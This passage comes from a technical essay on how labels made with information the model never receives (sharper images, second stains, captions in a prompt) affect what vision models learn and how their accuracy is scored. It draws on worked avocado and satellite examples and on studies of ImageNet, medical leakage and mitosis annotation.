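# Labels made with information the model will not have: annotator context and train-deployment mismatch in vision models

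## What the annotator sees and what the model sees

Supervised learning is the branch of machine learning in which a model learns a task from worked examples. In image recognition, each example pairs an image with a label that gives the right answer. The label may be a single word such as "terrier", a yes or a no, an outline around a tumour or a paragraph of description. Annotators supply the labels, and they are usually people, though other models now do much of the labelling. A training algorithm then adjusts the numbers inside the model (its parameters) until the model's output for each image is close to the label. *Neglected Free Lunch* (Han, Choe and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a transfer of human knowledge in two phases, from the annotator to the label and from the label to the model. Ordinarily, whatever the annotator looked up, remembered or guessed reaches the model only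 through its effect on the label.

Developers train a model on some of their labelled images, the training set, and hold back the rest as a test set. The model's accuracy is the share of test images on which its output matches the label. Developers use accuracy to predict how the model will do in deployment, when it runs on new images that nobody has labelled. The prediction is good only if the test images resemble those new images and the test labels are a fair standard for the model.

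In many vision projects, annotators see information that the model will never receive. Someone marking buildings on a coarse satellite image has a sharper image of the same place open beside it. A pathologist has a second stain of the same tissue, a radiologist has the patient's earlier scans, and a video annotator has the next few frames. The labels can be excellent and still depend on facts that the model's input does not contain. Sometimes this is harmless or even helpful, but sometimes it trains the model to output claims that its input does not support.

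### Why annotators get extra material

Suppose a grocer wants a phone app that can tell from a photograph of a whole avocado whether the flesh inside has gone brown. An assistant photographs 1,000 avocados and then has to label the pictures. She could study the skins on a screen, but this is slow, and a colleague doing the same would often disagree with her. She could instead cut each avocado open after photographing it. Almost anyone would choose this method, because one glance at the flesh gives a correct label that her colleague would agree with.

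Research teams want to give annotators extra material for the sake of speed, agreement and accuracy. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) reviews 132 publications on annotation quality and reports interviews with ten researchers who had worked on annotation teams. Seven of the ten said that cost and time kept them from regularly using human experts, whom they regarded as the gold standard. Most of those who managed annotation tried to reach high agreement between annotators, partly because they expected outsiders to demand it. One team, which was coding trial transcripts for gender stereotypes, had its annotators label longer stretches of text because it expected agreement to rise. As a result, three references to the same thing within one exchange counted as one, although the interviewee pointed out that repetition affects a listener. The study shows why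 teams want extra material, but because it is qualitative, it cannot show how much speed or accuracy that material brings.

Harvey and colleagues distinguish five sources of trouble, one of which applies to the avocados. They call an annotation impossible when the data item does not contain enough information to settle it. They separate this from ambiguity, where the instructions are too thin, and from error, where the annotator did not follow them. For impossible items, they suggest re-processing or filtering the data. Cutting the avocados open is another option, but it makes the annotation possible only for the assistant, since the app still receives only the photograph.

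Using knives also removes the warning that disagreement between the assistants would give. Two assistants working only from the skins would often disagree, and Harvey and colleagues note that low agreement on a large scale is likely to mean that a task is ambiguous or impossible. With knives, the two agree on everything, which is evidence that the labels are repeatable but has no bearing on whether they could be determined from a photograph.

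Annotators can also receive context that nobody thinks of as help. ImageNet, one of the most widely used benchmarks in computer vision, has more than a million images in 1,000 classes, and its labels began as search terms. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) describes the procedure. ImageNet's creators entered the name of a class into several search engines and collected the results. They then showed crowd workers a grid of these images with a description of that class, and asked them to select every image that contained such an object. The workers did not choose between classes or know what the other classes were. They could only accept the label already set by the search term or reject the image. A photograph found by searching for "American Staffordshire terrier" keeps that label, although "Staffordshire bull terrier" would look just as reasonable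 to most people.

When the annotator is a model, the extra information is whatever text its operators put in the prompt. Kulkarni (2026), in *Reason or Recite*, audited 44,040 machine-made training annotations for 3,670 traffic-camera videos. One model had produced a caption and an event description for each video. A second model turned these into questions, answers and step-by-step explanations, and for 910 of the videos the pipeline also used existing notes by human annotators. A model trained on these annotations receives only the video and a question. Yet a search for phrases such as "the provided description" flagged 10.1% of the explanations attached to scene descriptions, and about 1% of all explanations, as referring to the captions or notes. These figures are lower bounds, because the search misses explanations that rely on a caption or note without mentioning it.

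### The definition

X is the model input, meaning everything the model receives when it is in use. If the avocado app sent the shop's address along with the photograph, the address would also be part of X. Z is the annotator context, meaning whatever the annotator consulted beyond X, such as the cut fruit, the search term, or the captions in the prompt. Y is the label. We call Y a context-assisted label if the annotator had both X and Z, and an input-only label if the annotator had only X.

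Cases that give the model the same input X can have different labels Y. If a person who knew both X and Z could predict those labels better than a person who knew only X, the labels depend on something outside the input. The average of this gain in predictability over all possible inputs is the conditional mutual information of Y and Z given X, written I(Y;Z|X). The mismatch between annotator and model exists when it is above zero.

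The usual unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Let H(Y|X) stand for the average uncertainty about the label that remains for someone who knows X, and H(Y|X,Z) for what remains for someone who knows Z as well. Then

I(Y;Z|X) = H(Y|X) − H(Y|X,Z).

For a yes-or-no label with probability p of "yes", the uncertainty is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). The difference on the right is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the label probabilities given X do not depend on Z.

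Suppose that in 800 of 1,000 photographs the avocado's skin shows whether the fruit is brown inside, and that the other 200 photographs show identical dark, slightly dull skins. Of these 200 avocados, 60 are brown inside. Someone who has only the photograph can assign each a probability of 0.3 of being brown, which leaves 0.88 bits of uncertainty that cutting the fruit open would remove. Averaged over all 1,000 photographs, I(Y;Z|X) is about 0.18 bits. The best an app can do with the 200 lookalikes is to answer "sound" every time, which is right for 140 of them and gives an overall accuracy of 94%. Neither more training data nor a larger model can raise this maximum while the input stays the same.

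An annotator can use Z without creating a mismatch. Suppose browning always shifts the tint of the skin near the stem by an amount that a camera records but people overlook. The assistant still needs her knife to label the pictures, but a model could in principle work out every label from the photograph. Such labels are recoverable, which means that H(Y|X) is zero and therefore I(Y;Z|X) is zero too. Using the knife does no harm here, and it produces a training set from which a model can learn to read photographs better than the people who labelled them. A label is unrecoverable when no method could work it out from the model input alone, as with the 200 lookalikes.

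People's failure to see a cue is therefore weak evidence that a model can't recover the label from the image. Many ImageNet pictures contain several objects but have only one official label, which depends on the search that returned the picture. Tsipras and colleagues found that models choose the official label for these pictures much more often than they would by picking one of the objects at random. They conclude that the models exploit peculiarities of the dataset that people don't notice. In ImageNet, at least, the pixels therefore contain some of the information that a person looking at the picture would think was missing from it.

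The value of I(Y;Z|X) depends on the dataset over which it is computed. Suppose all 60 of the browned lookalikes came from one supplier, who puts a blue sticker on the fruit, and none of the 140 sound ones did. Within this shop, the photograph, sticker included, now determines the label, so I(Y;Z|X) is zero. In the next shop, the sticker may be unrelated to the fruit's condition, and the value is then back at 0.18 bits. The sticker is a proxy cue, meaning a feature of the input that correlates with the hidden context in the training data but may not in deployment. The relevant value is therefore the one computed under deployment conditions. It is also hard to estimate from data, because real photographs are almost never identical, so one cannot simply collect matching inputs and compare their labels.

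Labels can also meet the definition whether or not they are true. Z makes the labels more accurate in the avocado case, as is usually assumed, but it can also introduce errors. In the traffic data that Kulkarni audited, all the questions about a video derive from the same event description. One of the descriptions he checked by hand reported a collision that never occurs, and a whole family of questions was based on that collision. The resulting labels are false, but they depend on Z given X just as much as the knife labels do.

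### Leakage, noise, shortcuts, shift and privileged information

Machine learning has several established terms for things going wrong between data and deployment, and people easily file hidden context under one of them.

The closest is leakage, which *Leakage in data mining* (Kaufman, Rosset and colleagues, 2012) defines as the introduction of information about the prediction target that should not legitimately be available to the modeller. In 2008 the KDD Cup, a yearly data-mining competition, asked entrants to find breast cancers among suspicious spots in mammograms from 1,712 patients, of whom 118 had cancer. In *Breast Cancer Identification* (2008), Perlich, Melville and colleagues, whose team won, report noticing that the patient identification number predicted the disease. Of the 254 patients with numbers below 20,000, 36% had a malignancy, compared with 1% of the 414 with numbers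 between 100,000 and 500,000. The organisers later explained that they had combined examples from different time periods to get more positive cases. The pattern held in the contest's test data too, so the team used it. One task was to list as many healthy patients as possible, with disqualification for a single mistake. Models without the number typically listed a cancer patient within about the first 200 names, while models with it got to around 1,100 before doing so.

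In that contest, X contained information about Y that it would lack in any real clinic. With hidden context, Y instead contains information that X lacks from the start, so the remedy is different. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) cites a model that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether the patient took medication for it. Deleting that column removes the leak, but deleting a column from X would not help with the avocados because the extra information is in Y.

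Rosset, Perlich and colleagues (2009), in *Medical Data Mining*, give a rule against leakage that further clarifies the difference. For a prediction made at time t, everything in the input must have been on record by t. The rule does not restrict the label, which is supposed to come from after t, so nearly every forecasting dataset has hidden context in the sense defined above. People accept this because they expect forecasts to be uncertain. Hidden context is a problem with images because people tend to take a model's output as a report of what is in the picture.

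Random label noise comes from annotators' mistakes. Han and colleagues had crowd workers relabel COCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which annotators mark which of 80 kinds of object are present. With one worker per picture, the labels covered on average only 61.9% of the object classes on record for a picture. The missed objects were visible, and the usual remedy is to have more workers label each picture. Adding workers does not fix labels that depend on hidden context, because annotators who share that context will all give the same label, and the model still can't recover it from the picture.

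The formula separates labeling errors from hidden context. Suppose the assistant, using the knife, writes down the wrong label one time in twenty. For the lookalikes, H(Y|X) rises to about 0.904 bits. Her errors account for 0.286 bits of this, which is H(Y|X,Z), and hidden context accounts for the remaining 0.618 bits, which is I(Y;Z|X). If the uncertainty were all noise, H(Y|X) would be above zero and I(Y;Z|X) would be zero. The labels would still be unrecoverable, but knowing what the annotator had on her desk would not help to predict them.

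In shortcut learning, a model learns a rule that gets the labels right on the available data without doing the intended task, such as recognising an animal by the landscape behind it. Perlich and colleagues suspected a shortcut in the mammograms. If the patient groups differed in machine settings, deleting the identification numbers would not help, because the images would still reveal the group. They tested this with non-cancerous spots only, so that the disease could not affect the result. A simple model recognised two of the four groups from the image features with AUC scores of 0.865 and 0.75. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random member of the group above a random non-member, and guessing gives 0.5.) They concluded that any reasonable model could infer the group to some extent, and with it the patient's likelihood of cancer.

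A model can learn this kind of shortcut even when the evidence for the label is in the image, and the tumours here may have been perfectly visible. Hidden context adds labels whose evidence is missing from the input, so only a proxy cue like the blue sticker can reduce the model's errors on them.

Dataset shift means that inputs and labels occur together in different proportions in deployment than in training. Kapoor and Narayanan mention pneumonia-detection models that learned from one hospital's images and failed on another's because the hospitals generate images in subtly different ways. They classify this as leakage, under sampling bias, while others would call it shift, which suggests the terms are used loosely. Hidden context can cause errors without any shift. If the grocer runs the app in the same shop, with the same phone, on avocados from the same crates, three in ten of the lookalikes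 will still be brown inside. Shift becomes a problem when a model has come to rely on the sticker and is then used in a shop that buys from a different supplier.

Learning using privileged information is formally the most similar setting, since it also has an X, a Y and a Z. Han and colleagues define it as training with additional information Z that is absent when the model is in use. The developers keep Z and deliberately use it in training. In Han and colleagues' experiment, Z was where annotators clicked while selecting images. The clicks landed on the right object in 82.9% of the ImageNet images the team could check, and the team used them to steer the model towards the object and away from the background. Such a click points to something already in X, so it can guide learning without making the label depend on anything outside the image. In the problematic cases, by contrast, Z influenced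 the label but was not kept, and often the dataset has no record that it existed. Some training methods deliberately reintroduce the missing Z to repair this.

### Which way the test score errs

Leakage usually makes test scores too high, because the test data contain the same giveaway as the training data and the deployment data do not. Kapoor and Narayanan collected reports of leakage from 17 scientific fields, affecting 294 papers. An attentive developer may catch it, because the score can look too good. Rosset and colleagues describe a contest on hospital pneumonia in which the organisers had deleted the pneumonia codes from patients' records, so a record with no codes left gave the answer away. In one experiment, treating the number of codes as a set of categories instead of a quantity increased a model's AUC from 0.80 to 0.88. They argue that such a large gain from such a small change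 should have raised concern.

Hidden context can make a score understate how well a model reads photographs. An app that reads avocado skins perfectly still gets 94% against the knife labels, because 60 of its answers are marked wrong for browning that no photograph shows. The developer will probably conclude that the model is weak or the task is hard, and order more photographs. The 94% is still a correct forecast of how often the app will be right about the flesh, but a single accuracy figure does not separate that from how well the model reads photographs.

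Tsipras and colleagues collected new annotations for 10,000 ImageNet images and found that 2,156 of them contained two or more objects from the dataset's 1,000 classes. The accuracy of every model they examined fell by roughly 10% on those images. The gap practically vanished when they counted an answer as correct if it named any of the objects in the picture. Much of the apparent weakness came from models naming a different object from the one somebody had searched for, so Tsipras and colleagues call the standard score "overly pessimistic".

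The same images also show how an accuracy score can be misleading. For nearly a third of the multi-object pictures, the official label was not the object that people judged to be the main one, yet model accuracy on these pictures was still high. Some of this may be harmless, since certain classes almost always appear together and a model can learn which of the two is usually the label. But ImageNet's training and held-out labels came from the same procedure, so learning patterns introduced by search engines raises a model's accuracy on both, and the accuracy figure does not distinguish this from better object recognition.

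The effect is starker with the blue stickers. The app learns to answer "brown" for any lookalike with a sticker, and it scores 100% on held-out avocados from the first shop, which the assistant has also cut open. If half of the 200 lookalikes in the second shop carry the sticker, and stickered fruit is no browner than the rest, the app is wrong about the 70 sound avocados with stickers and the 30 brown ones without. Its accuracy is then 90%, which is worse than the 94% of an app that had ignored stickers. Hidden context can therefore also inflate a score through a proxy cue. A developer would not find this problem by checking the input for forbidden columns, because the input contains only photographs.

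Free-text answers make this even harder to notice, because scoring them usually means comparing them with a reference text. Kulkarni trained one model on the traffic answers without the explanations, and it learned to closely paraphrase unseen reference answers. On held-out questions that depended on a detail of the video, it tended to give the likely account, for example that a driver in a collision had run a red light. A second model, trained to cite moments in the video, reached the correct verdict on such questions. The references came from the same automatic pipeline as the training answers. The score measured similarity of wording, with 1 as a perfect match, and the false verdict got 0.57 while the true one got 0.61.

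## What a model learns from labels its input cannot explain

A hypothetical mapping agency wants a model to find houses in satellite images where each pixel covers 10 by 10 metres of ground. At that resolution, houses and small greenhouses both look like bright smudges, so the agency's annotators use a sharper image of the same ground to label each small patch "house" or "no house". The patches include 1,000 bright ones that look identical in the coarse images. The sharper image shows that 600 of these are houses and 400 are greenhouses, and the annotators label them all correctly.

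The coarse patch is the model input X, the sharper image is the annotator context Z, and the label Y is 1 for a house and 0 for anything else. During training, the model receives effectively the same input 1,000 times, labeled one way 600 times and the other way 400 times. What it learns depends on how the training algorithm scores its mistakes.

### The average over hidden contexts

Most classifiers output a probability, and developers usually train them with cross-entropy, also called log loss. The loss on one example is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right label. The loss is 0 if that probability is 1, 0.693 nats if it is 0.5, and 4.605 nats if it is 0.01. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

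Identical patches get identical outputs, so the model has a single probability of "house", q, for all 1,000. Its average loss is

L(q) = −0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q).

The slope of this curve, −0.6/q + 0.4/(1 − q), is zero only at q = 0.6, where the loss has its minimum of 0.673 nats. A more confident output of 0.9 would raise the loss to 0.984 nats, because the loss on each of the 400 greenhouses would then be 2.303 nats.

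The same calculation works for any input. The best output is always P(Y|X), the probability of the label given the input, and the law of total probability breaks this down by context:

P(Y|X) = Σ P(z|X) P(Y|X,z), summed over the contexts z.

The bright patches have two possible contexts. If the sharper image shows a tiled roof, the probability of "house" is 1, and if it shows glass, 0. The weights P(z|X) are 0.6 for tile and 0.4 for glass, the proportions in which the two kinds of roof accompanied this input in the training data. The model learns these proportions but not which roof a particular patch has, because nothing in the patch depends on the kind of roof.

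Nothing that receives only the coarse patch can reduce the remaining 0.673 nats (0.97 bits). The two images together determine these labels, so the whole amount is the conditional mutual information I(Y;Z|X) defined earlier.

Richard and Lippmann (1991), in *Neural Network Classifiers Estimate Bayesian a posteriori Probabilities*, gave short proofs of the general result for cross-entropy and squared error. They also tested it on artificial data with known probabilities. Networks with 24 hidden units, trained on 4,000 examples per class, followed the true probabilities closely wherever examples were plentiful. The estimates were worse with 1,000 examples per class or with only four hidden units. The result depends on having enough data, a flexible enough model and a training set with the right mix of classes. Richard and Lippmann also warned against treating outputs far from 0 and 1 as a sign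 that a network needs more training, since the classes may overlap. A developer who sees outputs for the bright patches stuck at 0.6 could easily make this mistake.

The same averaging occurs in robotic imitation learning, in which a student model copies a teacher's actions. The teacher is often a program with a full map, while the student has only a camera. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, prove that a sufficiently flexible student trained with cross-entropy learns the teacher's average behaviour over all the situations that look alike to the student. Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, give a condition for exact copying: given what the student sees, the teacher's action must not depend on anything else the teacher sees. This is the condition I(Y;Z|X) = 0 with actions in place of labels. If the teacher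 acts differently in two situations that the student can't tell apart, the student's lowest possible imitation loss is above zero.

Other losses average the labels differently. Suppose the annotators also record heights, and every house is 6 metres tall and every greenhouse 3. A model trained with squared error will output the mean, 4.8 metres, even though no building in the data has that height. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study models trained on people's choices between pairs of options. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects the choices but is missing from the model's input. They show that squared-error training on numerical ratings would recover the average rating, whereas the usual training on pairwise choices ranks each option by how often people prefer it to the others. The two methods can rank the options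 differently.

### Thresholds, changed mixes and missing images

An output of 0.6 is correct for the bright patches, but failures can still arise from six main sources: a threshold that turns 0.6 into "yes", a different mix of buildings in deployment, context that exists for only some of the training data, proxy cues, memorised labels, and output formats that require a definite statement.

Thresholding is the most common of these. If the agency counts every output above 0.5 as a house, the 1,000 patches with an output of 0.6 add 600 houses and 400 false positives to its map. Precision, the share of positive answers that are right, is 0.6. Raising the threshold above 0.6 removes the false positives but also loses all 600 houses, since no threshold can separate patches that have the same output. If the agency only wants a total, it would do better to add up the probabilities without thresholding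 them, because 1,000 outputs of 0.6 sum to 600 houses.

An output of 0.6 is right only while houses make up 60% of the bright patches. Suppose the agency uses the model in a farming region where they make up 20%. The patches look the same as before, so the model still outputs 0.6. At a threshold of 0.5 its precision falls to 0.2, even though the labels contain no errors. Its log loss is −0.2 ln 0.6 − 0.8 ln 0.4, or 0.835 nats, while a model that output 0.2 would get 0.500.

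Richard and Lippmann describe a correction that needs no retraining: divide each output by that class's share of the training data, multiply by its share in the new region, and rescale the results to add up to 1. On the bright patches alone, this correctly turns 0.6 into 0.2. But the correction assumes that each class looks the same on average in both places, which may not be true when context is hidden. Suppose the training data also contained 9,000 patches of bare field, so that houses were 6% of the total. The new region has the same number of fields but 200 houses and 800 greenhouses, so houses are 2% of the total. The correction now gives 0.32 instead of 0.2, because "no house" covers both fields and greenhouses, and the share of greenhouses within that class has roughly doubled. To get the right answer, the agency would have to know how common greenhouses are, which the labels do not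 record.

Developers often change the mix themselves by adding examples of whatever a model confuses most. Richard and Lippmann note that this can distort the model's probability estimates. If the agency added greenhouses until the two kinds of building were equally frequent, the model would learn a probability of 0.5 for each.

Uneven context is harder to notice. Suppose the sharper image exists for only half of the patches, regardless of what they show, and the annotators write "no house" when they don't have that image. They then label only 300 of the 600 houses as houses. The model learns a value of 0.3, so it misses every house at a threshold of 0.5.

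The test score does not reveal this if the annotators labelled the test patches in the same way. The model now predicts "no house" for every bright patch, which agrees with 70% of the labels. With full coverage, it predicted "house", which agreed with 60%. Measured accuracy has risen by ten points, while accuracy against the actual buildings has fallen from 60% to 40%. The outcome also depends on where the sharper images are missing. If they cover only the coast, and coastal patches are recognisable, the model can learn a house probability of 0.6 for bright patches on the coast and 0 for those elsewhere, so its map shows no bright-roofed houses inland.

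### Proxy cues

Suppose now that the bright patches differ only in whether a road is visible, and that one is visible beside 540 of the houses and 40 of the greenhouses. The road is then a proxy cue, like the blue sticker on the avocados. A model that uses it outputs 0.93 with a road and 0.14 without one, which reduces the loss from 0.673 to 0.318 nats. If half of the houses and half of the greenhouses stand beside a road in another region with the same mix of buildings, the model's loss there is 1.17 nats and half of its answers are wrong. A model that ignored roads would still have a loss of 0.673 nats.

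It is less obvious that unexplained labels can also push a model towards a proxy cue when the input does contain real evidence. Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, analyse this using label noise, and they point out that information missing from the input can be regarded as noise of this kind. They consider models large enough to memorise training examples. Such a model can learn the real evidence and memorise the examples whose labels contradict it, or it can learn the cue and memorise the examples that contradict the cue. Let n be the number of examples, γ the share in which the cue matches the true label, and η the share of labels flipped at random. Relying on the cue then requires the model to memorise

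n(1 − γ)(1 − 2η)

more examples than relying on the evidence. With 1,000 examples and a cue that is right 99% of the time, this is ten extra examples if the labels are clean, and only two if 40% of them are flipped. Qiao and Low prove, for linear classifiers, that the cue gives the solution with smaller weights once its greater simplicity outweighs the cost of memorising these extra examples. Standard training tends towards solutions with small weights, so noise makes the cue more attractive.

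Qiao and Low's simulation used the same figures of 1,000 examples and 99%. Without noise, the model made almost no errors on the cases where the cue failed. Those errors rose steadily as noise was added and fell with more data. *Freeze then Train* (2022) shows a related theoretical result, that training reliably produces useful features only if the real evidence is less noisy than the misleading cue.

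The evidence from photographs is weaker. In the Waterbirds dataset, water birds mostly appear in front of water and land birds in front of land. When Qiao and Low flipped 10% of the training labels, the accuracy of standard training on the worst-performing combination of bird and background fell from 86.7% to 61.4%. Some of this drop may be ordinary damage from wrong labels, so the drop does not measure reliance on backgrounds. Methods designed to resist misleading cues coped well with label noise on artificially coloured digits but had no clear advantage on photographs, and Qiao and Low suspect that the problem is less pronounced in practice. They flipped labels at random across the dataset, whereas hidden context affects the labels of particular lookalikes. Their work makes the mechanism plausible for hidden context but does not show how large the effect is.

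### Memorised labels

Real patches always differ slightly in their sensor noise and neighbouring pixels, and a large network can use these differences to fit every training label exactly. This is easiest when the dataset is small relative to the network. The training loss then falls towards zero, far below the 0.673 nats that should be unavoidable. On a new patch, the noise and neighbouring pixels are different and have nothing to do with the building, yet the network still gives a confident answer.

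In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) labelled 50,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten classes, as "animal" or "object". They then changed each cat's label to "object" with probability 0.3 and trained a network until it made no errors on the training set. The network called roughly 30% of new cats objects, though it had never been told which animals were cats, and other animals were largely unaffected. The best possible classifier would have called every cat an animal, since 70% of the cats had that label.

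In a further experiment, Nakkiran and Bansal varied the probability of mislabelling one class from 0 to 1. An ideal classifier would never give the wrong label when the probability was below one half, and always give it when the probability was above one half. Instead, the network's rate of wrong answers rose roughly in step with the rate in the training labels. They describe such a network as behaving like a sampler from P(Y|X). The effect disappeared when they stopped training early, before the network had fitted every label. But they do not expect more data to remove it if the network grows along with the data and still fits every label.

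The cats' labels were random, which makes them a good stand-in for labels that depend on an image the network never receives. If the result carries over, a network that has memorised the labels of the bright patches will answer "house" for about 60% of new ones, regardless of which are houses. It would call a greenhouse a house 24% of the time (0.6 × 0.4) and a house a greenhouse another 24% (0.4 × 0.6), for an error rate of 48%, compared with 40% if it always answered "house". It would also no longer output 0.6, the actual probability that a bright patch is a house. If its outputs are 0.99 and 0.01, its log loss on new patches is 2.22 nats, more than three times the unavoidable minimum.

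Errors of this kind can have little effect on an overall score. Only about 3% of Nakkiran and Bansal's training labels were wrong, because cats were a tenth of the pictures. An agency with 1,000 bright patches among 100,000 easy ones would see an error rate of about half a percent, but nearly all the errors would be on the buildings it had bought the sharper images to identify.

### Forced assertions

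Many vision models now write sentences instead of outputting one probability. The averaging result also applies to these models, because they choose each word using probabilities that developers train with cross-entropy. Suppose the annotators had captioned 600 of the patches "a house" and 400 "a greenhouse". A model that samples its caption from the learned probabilities is wrong 48% of the time, like the network that memorised its labels. A model that always picks the most likely caption is wrong 40% of the time. In both cases, the caption omits the probability, so readers can't see how uncertain the model was.

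Errors accumulate in longer captions. If a caption contains five independent details, each hidden from the model and each as uncertain as the type of building, a sampled caption gets all five right about 4% of the time. These details are hallucinations, statements that the input does not support, even though every training caption was true.

The annotators could see whether each building was a house or a greenhouse, so they had no reason to write "a house or a greenhouse". Because the training data contains no hedged captions, the best model of those captions gives hedging a probability of zero, even when the input doesn't show which it is.

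Weihs and colleagues use a thought experiment to show how much a student can lose by imitating a teacher who has information the student lacks. An agent faces four doors. The first gives a reward of 1 point but opens only with a code, which the agent has to find by trial and error. The other three are unlocked. One of them gives 2 points, and the other two each take 2 away. The teacher knows which door gives 2 points and always opens it. A student without this knowledge learns to pick among the three unlocked doors at random and loses two-thirds of a point on average. It would do better to find the code and get 1 point every time, but the teacher never demonstrates this because it doesn't need the code. Similarly, a caption that admits uncertainty is the best choice for a model that sees the coarse image, but an annotator who sees the sharp one has no need to write it.

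### The argument from label accuracy

People usually defend context-assisted labels by saying that context makes labels more accurate, and that more accurate labels make better models. Spelled out, the argument is roughly this:

1. An annotator who has both the model input and the context is right about the world more often than one who has only the model input.
2. Context-assisted labels are therefore more accurate than input-only labels.
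3. Training on more accurate labels produces a better model.
4. Therefore, annotators should use the context.

The first premise is usually true, but it can be false when the context is wrong. For example, the traffic data that Kulkarni audited included a description of a collision that never happened. If the first premise is true, the second follows, as long as "accurate" means accurate about the world and annotators use the context wherever they have it.

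The third premise is the weak one. It is true when the less accurate labels contain careless mistakes that the input could have corrected, and when the label can be recovered from the input, since the model can then learn cues that people overlook, like the tint near the avocado's stem. This is a serious reason to use context. But context does not help with patches whose label cannot be recovered from the input, because no model's accuracy on an input X can exceed the larger of P(Y=1|X) and P(Y=0|X), however good the labels are.

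The bright patches show that the third premise does not always hold. Suppose some annotators see only the coarse image, know that houses are more common, and write "house" every time. The table compares their labels with the two kinds of context-assisted label described above. It uses an assumed output of 0.99 for the model trained on their labels, and its last two columns measure each model against the actual buildings.

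| Annotators had | Labels correct | Model's output | Answers correct at a 0.5 threshold | Log loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sharper image for every patch | 100% | 0.6 | 60% | 0.673 |
| sharper image for half the patches | 70% | 0.3 | 40% | 0.865 |
| coarse image only | 60% | 0.99 | 60% | 1.848 |

Going from the coarse image to half coverage makes the labels ten points more accurate but the model's yes-or-no answers twenty points less accurate. Going to full coverage instead makes the labels forty points more accurate and leaves the accuracy of the answers unchanged. Log loss improves in both cases, so "better" in the third premise is ambiguous. Context-assisted labels can improve the model's probabilities without improving its answers, and whether that is useful depends on how someone uses the output.

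Pathologists have met the same problem with mitotic figures, which are dividing cells. Models look for them in tissue with the standard stain, but a second stain, PHH3, marks them more clearly. *Domain generalization across tumor types, laboratories, and species* (2023), a report on a competition to detect these cells, accepts that labels made with PHH3 are closer to the biological truth but warns against treating them as simply better versions of the standard-stain labels. Most of the additional cells labelled with PHH3 could not be distinguished in the standard stain, probably because the information was not there, so training on them could amount to training on noisier labels. The organisers inferred this from the labels and did not train models to check it. A later mitosis study did find an information mismatch of this sort, and *Mitosis Detection in the Wild* (2026) cites it as the reason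 for adapting its own labelling.

Even if context improves the model's probabilities, annotators should use it only if those probabilities reach whoever acts on the model's output, and thresholds and captions both discard them.

### When the averaged model is the best available

Defenders of context-assisted labels can reasonably reply that, with ample data, an unchanged mix and proper use of the probabilities, the model that outputs 0.6 is the best possible model for its input. No other model that receives the coarse patch can have a lower expected log loss. Log loss is a strictly proper scoring rule, which *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2004) defines as a rule under which a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the true probabilities. On this view, the labels are adequate, and the way to reduce errors is to give the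 model sharper images.

Ferrer and Ramos (2024) explain in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* that using a model's probabilities properly means choosing the action with the lowest expected cost. The available actions need not match the classes and can include declining to answer. Suppose that missing a house costs the agency 1 unit, listing a greenhouse as a house costs 5, and buying a sharper image of one patch costs 0.3. At a probability of 0.6, writing "house" has an expected cost of 2, writing "no house" costs 0.6, and buying the image costs 0.3, so the agency should buy the image. If it had used a model trained on the coarse-only labels, which outputs 0.99, it would have written "house", believing the expected cost was only 0.05. In this example, the context-assisted labels make the agency's decisions much better, even though the model can't tell the two buildings apart.

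I think the reply succeeds under its conditions, and they are not far-fetched for a system that passes its probabilities to a person or program that knows the costs. But the usual checks do not establish that the conditions hold. A model is calibrated if, among all the cases where it outputs 0.6, the label is positive 60% of the time. Ferrer and Ramos point out that a system which always outputs the overall proportions of the classes is perfectly calibrated but provides no information about individual cases. The agency's model is such a system on the bright patches, and it stays calibrated only as long as the proportions stay the same. In the farming region, where houses are 20% of the bright patches, writing "no house" has the lowest expected cost, 0.2. If the agency acted on the model's 0.6, it would instead pay 0.3 for a sharper image of every bright patch.

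## How knowing the answer changes what annotators say they see

One compromise between context-assisted and input-only labels is to let annotators consult the context but tell them to label only what the model input shows. The mapping agency's staff could use the sharper image to find each house, then keep the label only if the house is also visible in the coarse image. This works only if people who know what is there can still judge what they would have seen without knowing it. Experiments on hindsight bias, the tendency to judge something more visible or predictable after learning the answer, suggest that people are bad at this.

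*Information mismatch in PHH3-assisted mitosis annotation leads to interpretation shifts* (Ganz, Marzahl and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct test of this effect on labels for a vision model. Pathologists marked dividing cells with and without a second stain, and the researchers then trained and tested detectors on both kinds of label.

### Two stains of the same cells

Pathologists count dividing cells, or mitotic figures, because the count helps predict how aggressive a tumour is. They normally do this on tissue stained with haematoxylin and eosin (H&E), which colours cell nuclei blue-purple and most other material pink. H&E does not mark division, so the pathologist has to recognise it from the shape of the nucleus. In a clear case, the membrane around the nucleus has gone and the chromosomes have condensed into dark clumps, lined up or moving apart. Dying cells and unusually dark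 nuclei can look much the same.

The PHH3 stain uses an antibody that binds to histone H3, a protein in chromosomes, when it carries phosphate groups. A dye turns the marked nuclei brown, so they are easy to spot. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2017) write in *The value of phosphohistone H3 as a proliferation marker* that cells attach the phosphates between late G2, the stage just before division, and early prophase, the beginning of division. Cells remove them slowly from late anaphase to early telophase, when the two sets of chromosomes have separated.

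PHH3 and H&E stains give different results at the start and end of mitosis. In early prophase, a nucleus is already brown in PHH3 but doesn't yet have the shape of a mitotic figure in H&E. In late telophase, the shape is obvious in H&E, but the brown in PHH3 has faded.

*Improving mitotic cell counting accuracy and efficiency using phosphohistone‐H3 (PHH3) antibody* (Ibrahim, Toss and colleagues, 2022) reports the benefits that make laboratories like the second stain. Two pathologists counted mitotic figures in 97 breast cancers, once on a section with H&E alone and once on a section with both stains. With both stains, agreement between their counts rose from 0.514 to 0.820, where 1 is perfect, and the median time to count 3 square millimetres of tissue fell from 240 to 120 seconds. The median number of mitotic figures they found rose from 16 to 20.

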